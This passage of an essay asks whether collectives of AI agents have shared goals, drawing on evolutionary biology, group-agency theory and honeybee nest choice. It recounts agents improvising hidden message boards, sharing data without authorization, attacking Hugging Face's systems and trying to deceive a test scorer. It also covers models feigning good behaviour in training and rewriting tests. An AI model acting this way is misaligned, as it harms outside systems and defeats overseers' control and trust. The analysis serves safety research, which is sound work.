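The board's personal mailboxes show how hard it is to tell whether agents copied an idea or came up with it independently. One agent created a mailbox on 9 July, but nobody used it. About five hours later, a second agent had the same idea, apparently without knowing about the first. About eight hours after that, another agent saw a mailbox and explicitly copied it.

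The message board also had more than one inventor. OpenAI's agents had been leaving one another messages since May, and staff had noticed an improvised board in June, but the leaders responsible for incident response didn't recognize its importance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such signs. On 6 July, OpenAI erased the old messages. Two days later, new agents started two boards within about five hours of each other, and the founder of the larger one didn't know about the smaller.

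The habit was probably in the weights, because the new agents couldn't read the old messages and so couldn't have copied it from them. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent and to work with other agents through an official collaboration tool. The company thinks the model generalized from this to improvised channels, and that training then reinforced their use.

I think the evidence best fits a mixture of the second and third readings, together with a trained habit of helping. Individual goals explain why agents came to the board and what they worked on. The habit explains much of the help they gave, and imitation helps explain how quickly the attack and the board's conventions spread. The whole collective may have shared a goal, but little in the transcripts requires that explanation.

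### Experiments that could separate the readings

The three readings predict different behaviour in situations that researchers could create with harmless tasks:

| Situation | Shared goal | Parallel individual goals | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent has passed its task but can keep working | it helps the others | it stops | it joins whatever the others are doing |
| Helping would cost the agent a task it could pass | it helps if the others gain more | it refuses | it helps if it has seen others do so |
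| Many agents are working on a plainly useless project | it tries to redirect them | it ignores the project | it joins the project |

A trained habit of answering requests could look like a shared goal in the first two situations, so researchers would also need to test requests that help one agent but harm several others. An agent with a collective goal should refuse these, while one acting out of habit might not.

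Researchers could test whether shared weights matter by comparing boards used by copies of one model with boards used by several different models that are equally cooperative. They would also need to give some agents impossible tasks and no board, to see how many would attempt an attack alone. The existing investigation covered only agents that used the board, so it can't provide that comparison. OpenAI has deactivated the internal model and withdrawn it from research, so the experiments would have to use other models.

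### Why coordination is not evidence of a group maximand

Even if all 1,200 agents had wanted the same thing, the episode wouldn't be evidence that the collective had a maximand in Gardner and Grafen's sense, because there was no selection among such collectives. Like a single AI model, the collective didn't belong to a population of reproducing groups. The smaller board lost users to the larger one, but this wasn't selection of that kind, because neither board founded new boards that inherited its conventions.

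Smaller things, such as mailboxes and software tools, did spread by copying, but an idea can spread within a group without selection between groups. Training also shaped the agents before the episode. OpenAI found that serious unauthorized communication, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply during one training run. In the examples it gives, however, the reward depended on an agent's result on its own task, not on how its collective compared with others.

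A developer might select among collectives by running 100 separate boards with different conventions, keeping the ten whose members passed the most tasks, and starting the next 100 from copies of those boards' messages. Boards would then vary, reproduce and pass on their traits. Over many rounds, their conventions might become adapted to increasing the total number of passes, as long as selection within boards didn't work against this.

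The two reports also differ on whether the collective succeeded, and the answer depends on which quantity it is supposed to have maximized. OpenAI says the collective completed its objectives. Wijk and colleagues say the agents never found a general way past the scorer during the period studied. The agents succeeded if the objective was to get into Hugging Face's systems, but if it was to deceive the scorer, they had not done so by 13 July. Neither result could affect any descendants, because on 25 July OpenAI stopped training and running the internal model and the models derived from it.

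## Whether a maximand is a goal of the collective's own

A maximand is what selection has been shaping a group's traits to maximize. A goal, in the everyday sense, guides an agent's behaviour, so the agent changes course when it falls short. OpenAI's agents could have shared a guiding goal even though no selection among collectives had produced them. Selection could also shape a group to reproduce itself without giving it anything that guides its behaviour.

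### As-if goals

Biologists sometimes say that a worker honeybee eats her sisters' eggs because she wants the colony to rear the queen's offspring instead. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, accepts this as an account of why the behaviour evolved, but not of what happens inside the bee. Her nervous system is too simple and her behaviour too rigid for her to want that. She has only an as-if goal, which is the evolutionary function of her behaviour described as though it were her aim. *Concepts of agency in biology (Okasha 2023)*, a summary of a later paper, notes that this kind of description leaves open whether the organism really is an agent.

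An organism can also respond to something other than what its behaviour evolved for. Freshwater plankton move up and down during the day in response to light. Okasha thinks this probably evolved because light intensity correlates with something else, such as safety from predators. If so, an experimenter with a lamp could send the plankton to a more dangerous depth. Similarly, Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* points out that selection made our ancestors care a great deal about nutrition. But a hungry person wants to eat rather than to have descendants, and may enjoy a diet drink with no nutritional value. Organisms can behave in ways that helped their ancestors reproduce without pursuing fitness or knowing what it is.

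Treating a whole organism as if it had a goal still adds something to a list of each trait's function. It implies that the traits evolved because they contribute to the same end, and Okasha calls this unity of purpose. Organisms sometimes lack this unity. In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males carry an X chromosome whose genes destroy sperm that carry a Y. Most of the fly's traits promote its reproduction, but this one promotes the X at the fly's expense. An ant infected with a liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it, which lets the parasite complete its life cycle. An ant colony is similarly disunited when its queen and workers pull the sex ratio in different directions.

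Okasha had developed this idea in his 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*. According to Huneman's *Exploring the Conceptual Foundations of Post-Hamiltonian Evolutionary Biology* (2020), the book argues that a group has unity of purpose only if there is no selection within it. Gardner and Grafen hold that clonality is enough, but the book denies this, as did Okasha's earlier paper with Paternotte.

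The book compares fair meiosis to a "veil of ignorance", an idea from economics in which people choose rules without knowing who will benefit from them. A gene that can't bias meiosis can spread only by increasing the organism's total reproduction. This explains how an organism's many genes can come to serve one end, even if nothing in the organism represents that end.

### Evidence of a guiding goal

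The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a generous test for agency. A system counts as an intentional agent if we can predict its behaviour well enough by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts on them. Dennett calls this way of predicting behaviour the "intentional stance".

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) treats successful prediction only as evidence of agency. On his account, an agent must have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the ability to act on both. Neither kind of state has to be conscious.

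The two views can differ over the jumping spider *Portia*, which takes long detours around obstacles to reach its prey, even when this means losing sight of it. Okasha describes experiments showing that at each moment the spider follows a simple rule about horizontal lines in its field of view. We can predict much of what it does by assuming that it plans its route, even though it has no plan. Okasha thinks Dennett may be right that there is no sharp line between real and as-if goals, but he adds that many cases are clearly one or the other.

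Flexible behaviour is also only partial evidence of a goal. Philosophers have often looked for persistence (carrying on despite disturbances) and plasticity (reaching the same end by different routes). But a marble in a bowl rolls to the bottom from any starting point, and nobody thinks it has a goal. People who do have goals also often give up. Okasha concludes that if goal-directed processes have anything in common, it is probably an inner state that represents the goal and helps to produce the behaviour.

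The clonal aphids that feed alone have nothing of this kind as a group, although by the formal test their cluster is maximizing its reproduction. No aphid's behaviour depends on how the cluster is doing. If half of them began to starve, the others would go on feeding as before. Considering the group would therefore not improve a prediction of what each aphid does.

### A committee with views of its own

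A committee or firm can have a guiding goal without any history of selection between groups. List and the philosopher Philip Pettit argued in their 2011 book *Group Agency* that some groups are agents in their own right. List's *Group agency and social ontology* summarizes their view that good social science often has to ascribe beliefs and desires to groups, even though group agency has its foundations in individuals.

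The discursive dilemma shows why a group's views can differ from its members'. Suppose three partners run a bakery. They agree to open a second shop if and only if there is enough demand and they can afford the rent.

| Partner | Is there enough demand? | Can we afford the rent? | Should we open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Cleo | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

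Each partner is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions for opening the shop and then votes against opening it. If the partners treat every majority vote as the bakery's view, they will tell the bank that the plan is sound and tell the landlord that they don't want the lease.

They can avoid this by voting only on the two conditions and accepting whatever follows. The bakery then opens a shop that two of its three partners oppose. Alternatively, they can vote only on whether to open. The bakery then stays as it is, but without an agreed reason.

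The gap widens if the partners add a third condition, that they can find staff, and each partner doubts a different condition. Each condition passes by two votes to one, so the bakery opens a shop that every partner thinks it shouldn't open. List notes that in extreme cases like this, no member shares the group's view. The members' opinions taken together still determine the group's view, but we can't work out its view on a question just by counting their opinions on that question.

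The dilemma doesn't by itself make the bakery an agent, because a voting rule guides behaviour only if someone acts on it. But if the partners sign the lease and hire staff, we can predict their actions better from the bakery's view than from their individual views. List argues that when we can't explain a group's behaviour without treating it as an agent, we have a provisional reason to think it really is one. He excludes cases such as a strike, where the workers' individual aims explain what happens. His argument also allows for deep disagreement among the group's members.

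The bakery has a goal that guides it, even if it is the first firm of its kind and has never competed with another. A sceptic could reply that the partners are just three people who each intend to respect the vote. That may be true, but we can't predict what they will do from that intention alone. We also need to know the result of the vote, which may be something none of them wanted.

### How a honeybee swarm chooses a home

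A honeybee swarm may have both kinds of goal. The queen of a strong colony leaves with about half the workers, and they cluster on a branch. Several hundred scouts then look for a hollow to live in. Seeley and Buhrman (2001), in *Nest-site selection in honey bees*, treat the swarm as a unit that natural selection has shaped to choose well. This fits the near-absence of competition among honeybee workers, although the theorem's assumptions hold only approximately.

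Seeley and Buhrman tested swarms on a nearly treeless island off Maine, where bees had few natural places to nest. They offered each swarm one 40-litre nest box, a size bees like, and four 15-litre boxes, a size bees will accept. Four of the five swarms chose the large box. In one trial, the swarm chose the large box even though its scouts had found it nearly four hours after one of the small ones.

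A scout that has found a site returns to the cluster and performs a waggle dance, which shows other scouts the site's direction and distance. The better the site, the longer and livelier the dance, so good sites attract visitors faster. According to a 2006 American Scientist article by Thomas Seeley, Kirk Visscher and Kevin Passino, a scout's first dance for an excellent site may contain 100 or more circuits.

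A swarm can leave once there is a quorum of scouts at one site, even if the scouts don't all agree. Swarms began to prepare for flight when observers could see 15 or more scouts at a box at once, which meant that about 150 were visiting it in all. Swarms that had two excellent boxes to choose from regularly took off while some scouts were still dancing for each.

To check this, the researchers put five identical boxes side by side, so that scouts spread out among them and took longer to form a quorum at any one. The four swarms took an average of 442 minutes to leave, compared with 196 minutes with only one box. Once a quorum forms, scouts return to the cluster and make a piping signal, and the other bees warm up their flight muscles.

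If two sites are equally good, this race could end in a tie. Seeley et al. (2011) found that scouts can break the tie with a stop signal, in which a scout butts her head against a dancer and gives a short buzz. One signal usually has no immediate effect, but a dancer that receives several is likely to stop.

The researchers gave two swarms a choice between two identical boxes and painted the scouts pink or yellow according to which box they visited. While the swarms were deciding, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts that had visited the other box and 24 from scouts that had visited the same one. About 66% of dancers received stop signals in these trials, compared with 26% in trials with a single box.

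A small lead grows when scouts direct their stop signals at dancers for the other site. Suppose 60 scouts are dancing for one site and 40 for another, and each gives one stop signal. If all the signals go to the other side, the 40 receive an average of 1.5 signals each and the 60 receive about 0.67. The smaller group loses dancers at a higher rate and falls further behind. If the scouts signal to dancers at random, both groups receive an average of one signal each and the lead doesn't grow. In the mathematical model of Seeley et al., random signals leave a swarm deadlocked between equal sites. If scouts direct enough signals at the other side, the swarm settles on one site, and if one is sufficiently better, the swarm should choose it.

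The swarm meets List's conditions reasonably well. The number of scouts committed to each site represents how good the site is, and the swarm acts on that number by flying to the site that reaches a quorum. No bee has to compare all the sites or count the dancers. Seeley et al. liken the groups of scouts to populations of neurons that inhibit one another in models of how primates decide. If activity spread across many neurons can represent something, activity spread across many bees presumably can too.

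Swarms also adjust when a plan fails. In three preliminary trials, Seeley and Buhrman let a swarm develop a preference for a 40-litre box and then made the box's entrance four times larger, which bees dislike. The scouts abandoned the box, and each swarm chose a 15-litre one instead. One swarm took off towards its new choice within an hour.

The *Portia* spider is a reason for caution, because a few simple rules followed by each scout might explain everything the swarm does. A swarm also can't adopt a new aim, such as finding a small hollow, the way a firm can decide to change its business. But the rules work by producing a shared state that tracks the quality of each site and controls where the swarm goes, which is more than the spider has and much more than the aphids have.

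### Do trained systems seek what training rewards?

List suggests thinking of a firm as an AI system that runs on people instead of electronics. Researchers have long disagreed about whether an ordinary AI system's as-if goal becomes a goal that guides its behavior. Training makes a system look as if it is maximizing reward, but we can't tell from this whether it wants reward.

In their 2019 paper *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues distinguished the objective that training optimizes from any objective that the trained model itself pursues. The two may lead to the same behaviour during training but different behaviour later, much as a taste for sweetness once led people to nutritious food and now leads them to diet drinks. They also warned that a model with a different objective might behave well during training to avoid being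 changed.

In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alexander Turner argued against assuming that a model will want reward. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded behaviour. If a model solved a problem because it was trying to solve the problem, reward strengthens that tendency, even if the model never thinks about reward.

Suppose developers train a model to repair software and reward it when the software passes a set of tests. The model can't change the tests during training, but it can after release:

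| What the model wants | During training | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Working software | repairs the software | repairs the software |
| Passed tests | repairs the software | may rewrite the tests |
| Influence after release, for some other purpose | repairs the software | pursues the other purpose when it can |

All three models earn the same reward, so reward alone cannot make training favour one over another. GRPO, for example, compares answers only by their scores, whatever motives produced them.

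Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris made this the basis of their behavioural selection model in 2025. They treat motives as competing for influence over what an AI does, and each motive gains or loses influence according to the behaviour it causes. This kind of selection favours a desire for reward, a desire for something that being selected would make possible, and a mix of drives that together happen to produce well-rewarded behaviour. The follow-up post *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different results after release, depending on the motive. It also acknowledges that the model leaves out how an AI might change its motives by reflecting on them.

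When several motives would earn the same reward, the one a model develops may depend on what it learned earlier. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* points out that models first learn from a vast amount of human writing, which gives them concepts such as honesty and helpfulness. These concepts may shape their motives, although a model can understand honesty without caring about it. Natural selection had no comparable way to give animals the concept of fitness before it began to act on them.

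Evidence from 2026 is mixed. In Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market, selection for profit changed how the agents behaved although nobody had told them how they earned money, so profit was an as-if goal and couldn't have guided them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face kept looking for ways to deceive the test's scorer, so a passing score clearly guided much of what they did. But OpenAI had given them the task of passing the test, so the transcripts don't show whether training had made them want high scores in general.

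Better evidence would come from situations where the possible motives lead to different behaviour, such as when the software model can edit its tests. Ordinary tests of good conduct may not be enough. *From personas to intentions* warns that training could improve a model's results on such tests without changing its underlying motives.

### Three ways to arrange the copies

Even if every copy of a model wanted reward, the copies might just have separate goals. Whether they have a goal as a group depends on how they are connected. The bakery and the swarm suggest three signs of a group goal: the group has a state that represents its aim, it changes its method when the old one fails, and it has some way of dealing with members that work against the aim.

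Suppose a developer has 100 copies of a model look for security flaws in a large program. Partway through, the scanning tool they all use stops working, and one copy starts hiding the flaws it finds.

| Arrangement | Where the aim is represented | When the tool stops working | When one copy hides flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contact | separately in each copy's instructions | each copy has to discover the problem for itself | no other copy finds out |
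| Shared memory | in a file that all the copies read | one copy's note can redirect the others | others can correct the record if they check it |
| Coordinating agent | in the coordinator's plan | the coordinator gives out new instructions | the coordinator can replace the copy |

Copies without contact have no goal as a group, however alike they are. They may all switch to the same new tool, but only because each has the same weights and meets the same problem. We could fully predict the group's behaviour by predicting each copy separately. If the developer had bred the model over many generations for the total number of flaws that its copies found, the copies would have a maximand as a group, like the aphids that feed alone, but there would still be nothing that guided them as a group.

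A shared file makes a guiding goal possible but doesn't guarantee one. The copies could use it as a noticeboard for 100 private projects. They could also face the discursive dilemma, because copies with identical weights may read different parts of the program and reach different conclusions. Suppose the program is ready for release only if its login system and its payment system are both secure. One copy thinks both are, another doubts only the login system, and a third doubts only the payment system. If they settle every entry by majority vote, the file will record that both systems are secure and that the program isn't ready. To act consistently, the copies need a rule for resolving such conflicts, as the bakery did.

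Researchers could test whether a shared file holds the group's goal by editing the file. If it does, the copies should start looking for slow code when "find security flaws" is replaced with "find slow code". If only the suggested method is deleted, they should look for another way to find flaws. Researchers could also give one copy a conflicting instruction and see whether the others correct its work.

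A coordinating agent makes all three tests much easier to pass, but the goal may then belong only to the coordinator. The other 99 copies might be more like its tools than fellow members of a group. This differs from the swarm, in which no bee holds the plan or directs the others.

One way to find out would be to replace the coordinator halfway through with one that had a different aim. If the other copies followed the new orders, the old aim had belonged to the old coordinator. If they noticed the change, kept looking for flaws and refused to help with anything else, the aim would have outlasted the coordinator, as a firm's aims can outlast a manager, and it would be reasonable to call it the group's own.
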